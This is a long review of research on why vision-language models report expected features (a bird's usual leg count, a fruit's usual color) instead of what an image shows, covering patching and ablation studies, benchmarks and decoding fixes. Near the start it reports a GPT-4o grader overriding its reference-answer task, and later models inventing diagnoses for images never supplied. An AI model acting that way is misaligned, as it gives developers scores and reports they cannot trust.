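Hults and colleagues collect medical cases in which the exception mattered. One patient carried a 15 cm piece of catheter for 12 years while doctors repeatedly missed it on X-rays and CT scans. In a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions, routine readings missed lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. When CT scans taken for other reasons showed an extra rib, which is much like an extra leg, only about a quarter of the reports mentioned it, though some radiologists may have seen it and thought it not worth mentioning. Hults and colleagues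 caution that such misses have several possible causes, including distraction and stopping the search after the first finding.

Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o's knowledge affected how it graded another model's answer. The passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with remedies such as sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". The other model repeated the passage's claims, and GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

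On a small sample of 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement). Refusing to approve motor oil for a toothache is sensible in most settings. But the grader was supposed to compare the response with the reference answer, and a developer who relied on its score would wrongly conclude that the model had misread the passage.

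## Where in the network the expected answer wins

When a model gives the expected answer over the one its input supports, some part of the network has to give the expected answer the higher logit. Researchers look for that part by changing the model's internal activity while it runs and checking whether the answer changes. They have proposed the language model head, a few attention heads in late layers, and a band of layers around the middle. These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because some of them are answers to different questions.

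### Changing one component at a time

A language model keeps a vector for each position in the sequence, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. First, several *attention heads* add information copied from other positions, each using its own attention weights. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately and adds the result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 heads in total. Because each head adds a separate term, researchers can replace or delete that term without changing the model's weights.

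*Activation patching* uses two runs that produce different answers. Researchers copy a component's output from one run (the source) into the other (the target) and check whether the target's answer changes. If it does, that output was sufficient to change the answer, given everything else in the target run. *Ablation* tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers replace its output, usually with zero or its average, and check whether the behavior disappears.

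The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads both supply the information that strawberries are red. Copying either head's output into another run might be enough to produce "red", but deleting either one would change nothing because the other still supplies the information. Deleting a component can also spoil an answer by damaging the model in general, so an ablation experiment also needs to check a second behavior that the deletion shouldn't affect.

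Researchers often report patching results as a *restoration score*, based on the difference between the logits of two candidate answers:

restoration score = (difference after patching − difference in target run) / (difference in source run − difference in target run)

Suppose the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue" is −2 in the target run, +4 in the source run and +1 after patching. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between the runs. The odds went from about 7 to 1 for "blue" to nearly 3 to 1 for "red", and the model's answer flipped. If the two runs had started at −4 and +2, closing half the gap would have left the difference at −1 and the answer at "blue". For this reason, researchers also report the *flip rate*, the share of examples where the top answer changes.

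### Asking for the usual color

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues applied both methods to five models, using 467 pictures of recolored objects. They asked, for example, either what color the strawberry in the picture was or what color a strawberry usually is. The models almost always answered the question about the picture correctly. When asked for the usual color, they often gave the color in the picture, and their accuracy was only 17.7% to 55.7%. The typical error in this experiment is therefore the reverse of prior override.

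For the patching, the researchers kept only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, leaving 73 to 212 per model. The two runs used the same picture and differed only in the question. The researchers made all their changes at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

They first copied the whole residual stream at that position, one layer at a time. At least 80% of the effect built up within 7 to 16 consecutive layers, starting 52% to 76% of the way through the network. Copying from the run about the picture switched answers to the picture's color at an earlier layer than the reverse copying switched them to the usual color. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which has 32 layers, copying from the picture run flipped half of the answers by layer 12, while the reverse took until layer 31. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the gap was only three layers.

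They then scored every head in both directions and selected those more than two standard deviations from the average, which came to 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads. Most of these were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer toward that of the source run, while the rest moved it away. The table shows the effect of deleting the output of all the promoting heads.

| Model | Accuracy on the usual color | Heads removed | Usual-color answers flipped | Answers about the picture flipped |
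|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

A cutoff of two standard deviations would select about 4.5% of the heads if the scores followed a normal curve, so their small share is unsurprising by itself. The flip rates are much better evidence. Without the promoting heads, the models gave the color in the picture for 68% to 96% of the questions about the usual color, while 0.8% to 7.5% of their answers about the picture changed. General damage to the model would have affected both kinds of answer. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models report what is in the picture by default, unless a few late heads override it with stored knowledge.

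The heads seem to do this in two stages. Some of those in the latest layers output the color itself. When the researchers translated the change in these heads' output between the two questions into words, the color in the picture was among the top 20 tokens in over 80% of examples. For most of the other selected heads, the color almost never ranked that high, so they probably control which information gets through. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads put on average 19 to 24 percentage points less of their attention on the image when the question was about the usual color. In the PaliGemma models this share hardly changed, so the heads must work differently there.

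In some models, the heads are also highly redundant. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4% of the answers, and 85.5% of the examples that flipped when all 21 heads were removed did not flip when any one of them was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B, one head alone accounted for 58.7%.

The heads handle more than color. When the researchers repeated the search with a few dozen more unusual pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, they found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again. Removing the heads selected in this search flipped 38% to 59% of the answers based on knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture. The samples had only 17 to 33 pictures per model, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

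### Why this does not explain a miscounted leg

The heads may carry information about the question rather than the remembered color. Since only the wording differed between the two runs, a head that passes on the word "usually" would look the same as one that supplies "red". Removing the first kind of head might make the model answer as though asked about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran a second search in which the question stayed the same and the picture changed between the ordinary and the recolored version.

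Removing the heads from this second search flipped 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The researchers point out that even the highest figure is well below 68%, which supports their view that answers based on the picture are more robust. But in three of the five models the asymmetry reversed. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for instance, removing the heads flipped 40.6% of the answers about the picture and only 1.4% of the answers about the usual color. Answers based on the picture can therefore depend on particular heads too, and some of the original asymmetry comes from how the researchers chose the heads.

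The link to the three-legged peacock is weaker still. In that case, the model is asked about the picture but gives the usual number of legs. Lietzow and colleagues studied models that were asked for the usual color, and kept only examples without errors. Their results show how a model retrieves an expectation on request. The same heads might also supply "2" when nobody has asked for the usual number. To find out, researchers would have to remove those heads while a model is miscounting the legs and see whether the count improves.

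### When the question is about the picture

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues studied a closer case in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They asked ten models for the color of a recolored object, such as a blue banana, and examined why some answered "yellow". They used the *logit lens*, which applies the language model head to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which answer scores higher at that layer.

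The color in the picture took a stable lead 36% to 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. By the last layer it was ahead for 58% to 96% of the pictures, so most answers still followed the picture. An earlier lead was not necessarily more reliable. The crossover came at similar depths in LLaVA-OneVision (60%) and InternVL2 8B (66%), but the picture won 96% of the time in the first and 58% in the second. Across seven models, the average size of the final lead predicted success much better than the depth at which the lead appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.847. This result is close to circular, though, because the researchers counted an answer as a success when the final lead was positive.

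The patching experiment ran nine of the models on the blue banana and replaced some of their internal states with states from a run on an ordinary yellow one. Replacing the states at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the color in the picture to the usual color. Replacing only the states at the image positions had almost the same effect in most models. Replacing only those at the text positions changed 0% to 2% of the answers, and replacing only the one at the last position changed 0% to 1%.

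These results show that the color was still stored at the image positions at those layers and that later layers used it, but they do not show how an expectation wins. "Yellow" is both the usual color of a banana and the color of the banana in the source picture, so a model with no expectations about bananas would have flipped in the same way. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that none of the 900 patched examples flipped in the other direction, but states from a yellow banana could hardly have produced "blue". A more informative experiment would start from the runs in which a model called the blue banana yellow and test which change corrects the answer.

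The crossover is also a poor guide to where researchers can change the outcome. Pushing InternVL2's internal states toward those for recolored pictures raised accuracy by 3.4 points when done at layer 3, but by only 0.3 points at the crossover layer.

The depth of the patch probably explains why patching the last position did almost nothing here but worked so well for Lietzow and colleagues. If researchers replace the last position's state early, later heads can still read the original color from the image positions and undo the change. When Lietzow and colleagues varied the picture, most of the effect at the last position likewise appeared only in the second half of the network.

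Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced a similar handover for numbers. They used activation patching on 100 pairs of pictures of black dots that had the same layout but different counts. The count was mostly at the image positions before layer 15 and moved into the text positions between layers 15 and 22. The correct number ranked first by layers 27 and 28. Black dots have no usual number, so these results show how a count moves through the network when no expectation competes with it.

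### Two pathways for absent objects

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, worked with actual errors. They put 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial set to each of five models. The procedure had five steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.
2. Add enough random noise to the image vectors to reduce the model's accuracy to chance.
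3. Repeat the noisy run with one component restored to its value from the normal run. A component here is all of a layer's attention heads together, or its MLP.
4. Measure how far this moves the difference between the logits.
5. Compare the effect on questions where the model correctly said "no" with the effect on questions where it wrongly said "yes".

The researchers call the components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect on errors the hallucination pathway. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, while the hallucination components were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network. Together the pathways contained 26 to 48 components per model, or about a third to three-quarters of those tested. Lietzow and colleagues found only a handful of heads, but the components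 counted here are much larger than heads.

To test the hallucination pathway, the researchers reduced its components' output to a quarter or a half of the normal strength. On 400 new questions, this cut hallucinations by 40% (LLaVA-v1.6) to 76% (Llama-3.2-Vision) and lowered overall accuracy by no more than 2 points. In LLaVA, they had to limit the change to the ten strongest components, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. LLaVA's 40% reduction was a drop from 5% to 3%, or about four questions.

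Two controls support the result. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components slightly increased hallucinations in the three models tested, including a 7.2-point increase in Llama-3.2-Vision. Deleting the grounding pathway reduced all five models to chance performance.

Every error in the comparison was a "yes" and every correct answer was a "no", so the pathway may promote "yes" answers in general rather than expected objects. Many results with POPE could be explained the same way. Fewer false "yes" answers should also raise overall accuracy, so where accuracy stayed level or fell, the model must have denied more of the objects that were present.

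The researchers then applied the same settings to another benchmark, AMBER. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36% to 47% in three models, but errors about attributes fell noticeably in only two. Liu and colleagues suggest that relational errors, like reports of absent objects, come from co-occurrence, while attribute errors may come from imprecise vision. If so, the pathway may contribute little to errors about an animal's leg count, since the number of legs is an attribute.

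Restoring grounding components moved the logits toward the right answer on questions the model got right, and toward the wrong answer on questions it got wrong. The method cannot support the researchers' further conclusion that, on the questions the model got wrong, the visual evidence was not missing and language expectations had taken over the components that normally carry it. The normal run on those questions ended in the wrong answer, so restoring parts of it should push toward that answer whether the cause was an expectation or a misperceived picture.

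### Heads that switch sides

Knowing where an expectation enters is most useful if the same components always do the same job. Early research on text suggested that they might. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, described separate "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers of language models. They could make a model rely more on what it had learned or more on the prompt by pruning one group or the other.

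Gaotang Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles are not fixed. They gave Gemma 2B, a small text-only model, prompts that contradicted what it knew about capital cities. Some prompts contained a single false sentence, and others a coherent paragraph of false supporting detail. The researchers then removed heads one at a time.

With the single sentence, removing any one of four influential attention heads raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 11 to 18 percentage points, so these heads had been pushing the model toward the memorized answer. With the paragraph, removing one of these heads lowered that probability by 13 points and removing another lowered it by 17, so these two were now pushing the model toward the prompt's answer.

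The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. With the paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%. This is probably because each head works on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so removing one head changes what later heads do.

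The heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified were more stable, since most of them turned up again with very different pictures, but both sets of pictures came with the same two kinds of question. Gaotang Li and colleagues reversed a head's role by changing how the conflict was presented while keeping the facts the same. It is therefore risky to assume that a head that supplies the usual color on request does the same when a model miscounts legs.

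### Disagreements that come from different tasks

Some researchers place the problem near the start of the network. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests such as "Describe the four waterlilies" when the picture had three. The models repeated the false number 43% to 64% of the time. Removing between three and ten attention heads reduced this to between 1% and 10% and barely affected ordinary counting. In two of the models, at least half of the ten most influential heads were in the first layer.

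This is consistent with the evidence for late heads. The false number is in the prompt, so a head can copy it immediately, whereas a model has to retrieve a strawberry's usual color from what it has learned. Text-only models also seem to settle such conflicts late. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts with a false capital. In every model family they tested, the memorized answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

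The idea that models follow the picture by default also seems at odds with VLMBias, where about three-quarters of the answers matched the expectation. Here too the tasks differ, because color covers most of an object and needs no further processing, while counting requires the model to find several small parts and combine them. If the count reaches the last position late or weakly, there may be little to outweigh the usual number. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since probes could read the true count early in the network but could read the model's stated count only in the final layers.

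### Disagreements that remain

Researchers disagree about whether attention heads or MLPs favor the expected answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models pictures such as a wolf howling at the sun and had them complete "The wolf is howling at the". Using the logit lens, they found that the attention part of each layer tended to favor what was in the picture ("sun") and the MLPs tended to favor stored knowledge ("moon"), most strongly in the last layers. Lietzow and colleagues argue instead that attention heads bring in the stored knowledge and MLPs only amplify it.

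Both groups tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B, so the choice of model cannot fully explain their different results. Ortu and colleagues recorded which answer each component's output favored, while Lietzow and colleagues recorded what changed when they removed a component's output. An MLP could favor "moon" even if the model would still answer "moon" without it. Ortu and colleagues also found individual heads that favored stored knowledge, which an average over a whole layer would hide. An MLP might also retrieve "red" at the word "strawberry" for a head to copy to the last position. Since Lietzow and colleagues changed only the last position, they would have detected the head but missed the MLP.

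The other open dispute is whether the language model head causes hallucinated objects. Yifan Li and colleagues concluded that it does because probes on earlier states outperformed the model's answers. Liu and colleagues used nearly the same kind of question and found causes in earlier components. Each group reduced hallucinations by changing only the part it had identified, so neither result settles the dispute.

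The logit lens gives a better reason to doubt that the head is the source. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to say which numbered dot a line would hit. The right answer, "1", briefly led in layers 35 to 45, with a probability of 40% to 50%. Between layers 45 and 63, answers centered on "5" replaced it, which people also tend to report. The same language model head produced "1" from the middle layers and "5" from the last one, so the change must have happened in the layers between them.

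That experiment had one model and ten trials per wording, and a visual illusion differs from a familiar fact about peacocks. The head was also trained on the last layer's output, so its readings of earlier layers may be misleading. But if the head were the main source of such errors, the right answer should have persisted until the last layer, and it did not.

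## Whether larger, newer and reasoning models make fewer such errors

Experiments on a model's internals require access to its weights, so most such experiments used open models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and probably much larger. They also reason in writing before they answer, and some can crop and enlarge a picture. Developers tend to make these changes together, so a better score alone does not show which one helped.

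### Size

In some comparisons within a model family, the larger, newer or reasoning model makes fewer such errors, and in others it makes more. The table includes earlier results on false capitals and masked objects, and two results on the worked examples that Wang and colleagues put in the prompt. It also includes a result from *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which tests whether models reviewing earlier written reasoning use the picture again or just reuse the text.

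| What the test measured | Smaller model | Larger model | Which followed the input more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the memorized capital instead of the prompt's (most common countries) | Qwen3-14B: 0.3% | Qwen3-32B: 9.3% | Smaller |
| Denied masked objects | Qwen2-VL-2B: 94.2% | Qwen2-VL-72B: 64.2% | Smaller |
| Used the picture when reviewing earlier reasoning | Qwen3-VL-8B: 44.9% | Qwen3-VL-32B: 60.0% | Larger |
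| Points gained from 16 examples, altered leg counts | Qwen3-VL-8B: 8.6 | Qwen3-VL-32B: 32.6 | Larger |
| Points gained from 16 examples, all altered pictures | Qwen3-VL-32B: 15.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B: 27.2 | Larger |

The result for capitals depends on which models are compared, since Qwen3-Base 14B gave far fewer memorized answers for common countries than the 4B version. The masked objects are clearer evidence that the larger model did worse, although Qwen2-VL-72B also answered "yes" somewhat more often when objects were visible.

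CounterCount (Alzahrani et al.) provides the most direct evidence for images. In most open-weight families, larger models were more accurate on altered images and had lower bias rates, but the reverse was true in the Gemma-3 family. Across companies, too, larger models were not always more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026 and presumably much larger than the open models, scored 96.9% on ordinary images but 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4 31B scored 64.6% on altered images.

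A study of engineering problems suggests how all these results could be true. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave 14 models 25 hard problems that span more than one physical regime, so a familiar formula may not apply throughout. Seven models solved 22 to 25 of them. The middle group, from Claude Sonnet 5 (13 solved) to Claude Opus 4.8 (19 solved), mostly erred by taking recognizable textbook shortcuts. The errors of two weak models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, mostly fit no named pattern.

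A model must learn the textbook method before it can misapply it. Errors that come from expectations may therefore become more common as models improve, then rarer as they improve further. The study supports this idea only loosely because its models differed in more than size.

### Newer models

Newer models from the same company do not always make fewer of these errors. In the riddle study of June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues estimated how often each model looked for a trick in a riddle that no longer had one. The rate fell from 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's models, it was 58.5% for GPT-4.1 and 68.4% for GPT-5.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

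Without examples, a newer Qwen model did worse than an older one. On Wang and colleagues' ordinary and altered pictures combined, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 69.9% and the newer Qwen3.5 27B scored 44.1%. With 16 examples, the newer model's score rose to 74.5%, so it could evidently do much of the task but did not do so by default.

Results from November 2026 show that recent models still make the counting error. *BaseRSI* (2026) tested proprietary models on two pictures from VLMBias. In all 21 runs, which covered seven effort levels, the models answered "two" when asked to count the legs of a rhea (a large flightless bird) with three. For a wolf with five legs, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its runs, and the answer in the other 18 runs was "four". The paper uses these pictures to illustrate its own method, so they may be harder than most. Two pictures are also too few to show whether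 models have improved on GPT-5's 30.72% for the whole benchmark.

Models of the same period do very well on other visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests models and people on distances and positions in a scene after a movement. On questions about which objects are closer or further left, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89.5% and people scored 87.2%. On harder questions, such as how many objects are within a certain distance, they scored 85.6%, 80.6% and 71.3% respectively. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets. People also made an error much like prior override. When the movement changed the depth order of objects, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement.

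Models now handle trick questions in text much better than they used to. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test that includes such questions, a group of nine people scored 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. By November 2026, the SimpleBench team had crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model.

A single error rate per model can be misleading when testing how models respond to missing images. *Hearsay* (July 2026) asked models to diagnose medical images that nobody had supplied. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of cases when the prompt contained "skin mole", but always declined when it contained "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 did not depend on the exact word in this way. A newer model could therefore appear to have stopped making this error merely because a test used different wording.

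### Humanity's First Exam

The broadest recent test of easy questions is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026), which reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must give 16 correct answers, one for each variant on each of four tries.

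The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they could solve every family at least once. Under the stricter rule, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families passed, while Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. People averaged 90.8% on a single try, less than the best models.

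If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families, since 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. Its errors must therefore cluster on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Asking such a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer would often repeat the mistake.

Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers as failures of visual perception. These include misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Only 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so questions with an image were at least about twice as likely to be answered incorrectly as those without.

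These figures are not bias rates, because nobody has a strong expectation about, for example, how many mugs are steaming, and a wrong count there may simply reflect weak perception. The exam shows that vision is still the least reliable part of the best models, so expectations can decide the answer when there are any.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. The researchers kept an original question only if, in May and June 2026, at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. High scores from later models suggest real progress on known weaknesses, though some of the original errors were probably slips that would not have recurred. Two of the five models were from Google, two were from Anthropic, and one was from OpenAI. If new models inherit errors from their predecessors, this mix slightly favors OpenAI in the ranking.

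### The same model with and without reasoning

The simplest way to test the effect of reasoning is to switch it on in one model and keep the pictures the same. In CounterCount, the 3.8-point gain from reasoning came with a 3.2-point drop in the bias rate. These small changes are approximate because Alzahrani and colleagues ran the reasoning condition only once and used a different method of choosing tokens. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

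Reasoning can also improve one kind of answer while harming another. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what the supplied material directly showed from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a model can answer the first kind of question by rereading the material, but has to simulate events to answer the second, which gives it more chances to invent plausible steps.

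In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) found much larger effects when a false sentence supported the expected answer. They tested six models on 499 pictures of strange scenes in April and May 2026. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly and when the prompt told them to compare the picture and the sentence step by step.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change (points) |
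|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 48.1% | +40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 41.7% | 55.1% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 65.1% | +12.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 39.5% | −9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 46.2% | −20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 77.8% | 55.5% | −22.3 |

The average gain is only about 2 points because large gains in some models offset large losses in others. The three models that improved had the lowest scores to begin with, apart from Kimi-K2.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the direct prompt also told models to give the picture priority. GPT-5.1's large gain also depends on the particular sentences used. When GPT-4o rewrote the false text for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the direct prompt.

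### When reasoning elaborates the expected answer

A run from *BaseRSI* shows how reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing. The open model's reasoning included the line "the animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs", and its answer described the legs as "one planted straight down and one angled to the side". Those details fit the picture, but the animal in it had three legs, and the answer left one out. The model answered "two" in 9 of 10 runs.

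Each sentence a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If an early sentence states the usual number, the model can base later sentences on that text instead of the picture. *Recompute or Reuse?* supports this account. With earlier reasoning in the prompt, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-32B used the picture 60.0% of the time and the Thinking version only 31.8%. The gap between the 8B versions was 22.3 points. Yet when the models had only the earlier reasoning to use, the Thinking versions adopted its answer less often than the Instruct versions did. The Thinking versions therefore seem to have had trouble using the picture alongside the text, rather than preferring text in general. The two versions also differ in training, so the result cannot show how longer reasoning would affect a single model.

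Some kinds of reasoning step may be especially prone to hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports that steps based on loose association contained hallucinations about five times as often as ordinary steps. However, GPT-5 and three people labeled the steps, and they may have been more likely to label a step associative when it mentioned something absent from the picture. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that longer reasoning predicts hallucination fairly well (AUC 0.776), but as with VLMBias, harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

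*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found that thinking made a warning about illusions more effective in Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. But when the models still said that one side looked larger, thinking made them more consistent in choosing the side that the illusion makes look larger. That choice is not always a mistake, since some of the questions asked how the picture looked.

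A model may reason correctly and still give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *Hearsay*, models sometimes wrote that no image was present but filled in the diagnosis field anyway. Claude did this in 66% of its invented diagnoses in the condition where the patient's details affected them most. A program that reads only the diagnosis field would miss the statement that there was no image.

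### Zooming, cropping and drawing

Reasoning cannot add detail that the image vectors lack, but enlarging part of the picture can. In *BaseRSI*, the open model normally received the five-legged wolf as 84 image tokens, 36 of which covered the legs. An edited view raised the total to 2,124, with 910 covering the legs. In a successful answer on the three-legged rhea, the model traced each leg separately to the ground. Other methods applied to the same model were right in 7 of 31 runs on the rhea and 6 of 31 on the wolf.

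This suggests that some apparent cases of priors overriding the input come from weak evidence. However, the larger view also prompts the model to attend to the legs, so the extra detail may not be the only reason it helps. o4-mini had image tools but did not use them on most VLMBias questions, so having such tools is not enough.

Drawing new images is less promising. *See2Think* (2026) compared ordinary written reasoning with two methods in which models planned changes to an image, with or without receiving the resulting picture. The three methods scored about the same on real-world scenes, but reasoning from the original picture worked best on flat diagrams and puzzles. Corrupting the returned pictures could lower scores even where correct ones had helped little, so a model can depend on a tool's output without gaining much from it.

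### Predicting a new model's errors

A new model's general scores poorly predict whether it will count an unexpected leg in a picture. The error is most likely when the subject is very familiar and the unusual part covers little of the picture. Increasing the model's reasoning effort will probably help only slightly, and enlarging the relevant part of the picture is more likely to help. For altered text, models from different companies differ too much for a model's release date to predict its score.

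When test questions enter training data, it is harder to predict whether newer models will make fewer such errors. VLMBias has been public since 2025, and Alzahrani and colleagues have released CounterCount. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private. But its categories come partly from AI mistakes that had spread on social media, and developers can train on similar questions without seeing the private ones.

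The rhea example shows no sign of contamination, since a model that had memorized the benchmark's answer would have said "three". But training on altered pictures could also teach a model to expect extra legs. Wang and colleagues' worked examples had a similar effect, raising Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on altered leg counts by 32.6 points but lowering it on ordinary ones by 7.0. A higher score on altered pictures is therefore more convincing if accuracy on ordinary pictures does not fall, and if researchers made both sets after the model's training ended.

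## Which corrections work, and what their success shows

Researchers have tried to correct these errors in three ways. Some change what a model learns, usually by training it to prefer accurate answers to hallucinated ones. Others leave the model unchanged but alter how it chooses tokens from the logits. A third group alters the model's internal activity, for example by increasing its attention to parts of the image. Most of these researchers wanted to stop object hallucination, so their results provide little direct evidence about whether these methods help a model notice a peacock's third leg.

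### Subtracting the expectation

*Contrastive decoding* chooses tokens by comparing logits computed with the evidence to logits computed with the evidence removed or degraded. The idea began with text-only models, where a smaller, weaker model supplied the second set of logits. With images, the same model runs twice:

adjusted logit = (1 + *a*) × logit with the image − *a* × logit without the image

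The constant *a* sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. The table applies the formula to two birds, with invented logits.

| | With the image | Without the image | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-legged bird, "two" | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Three-legged bird, "three" | 4.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary bird, "two" | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary bird, "three" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The correction fixes the model's answer for the three-legged bird but makes its answer for the ordinary bird wrong. The model had correctly favored "two" for the ordinary bird, but seeing the picture had raised the score for "three" by 2.0 and for "two" by only 0.2, and the formula counts each change twice.

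In the odds rule, the logits without the image give the prior, and the change from adding the image gives the evidence. Contrastive decoding keeps the prior and multiplies the log of the likelihood ratio by 1 + *a*. With *a* = 1, evidence of 100 to 1 counts as 10,000 to 1. In the peacock example, where the prior odds were 999 to 1 against three legs, this raises the probability of three legs from 9% to 91%.

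The drawback is that the corrected model now reports three legs whenever it counts three. By the earlier calculation, such a model makes about ten times as many errors on a typical mix of peacock pictures as one that always answers "two". On a benchmark with equal numbers of ordinary and altered birds, though, its accuracy would be 99%, compared with 50% for the model that always answers "two".

### NoLan

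NoLan, which Ren and colleagues published in February 2026, computes the second set of logits without the image. One of their examples is a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. LLaVA-1.5-13B gives the number of dwarfs as seven, with or without the picture.

The basic version uses *a* = 1. NoLan-Plus sets *a* separately for each token, according to how much the image changed the model's probabilities:

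*a* = 0.8 × (tanh(1/*D*) + 1)

*D* is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The tanh term lies between 0 and 1, so *a* is close to 0.8 when the image changed the probabilities a lot and close to 1.6 when it barely changed them. Ren and colleagues chose this rule because the divergence was lower when LLaVA-1.5-7B answered wrongly (0.46) than when it answered correctly (1.20). But tiny changes are also the most likely to be noise, and no value of *a* will help if the image changed nothing.

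They justify the method with the encoder test mentioned earlier. For each POPE question the full model got wrong, they measured how closely the CLIP encoder's vector for the picture matched its vector for "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. This test was hardly more accurate than always answering "present".

The published precision and recall imply that about 82% of the model's errors were denials of objects that were in the picture. The encoder detected 98.3% of these objects. When the model had confirmed an absent object, the encoder test correctly rejected it only about 15% of the time. A stricter cutoff for a match might have done better, but as it stands the test doesn't show that the encoder's output contained the information that those objects were absent.

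NoLan's gains on POPE also depend on the baseline. Ren and colleagues compared it with *sampling*, which draws each token at random, rather than *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. The last column of the table gives greedy scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same MSCOCO photographs, taken from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025).

| POPE set | Sampling | NoLan-Plus | Greedy decoding |
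|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 81.9% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

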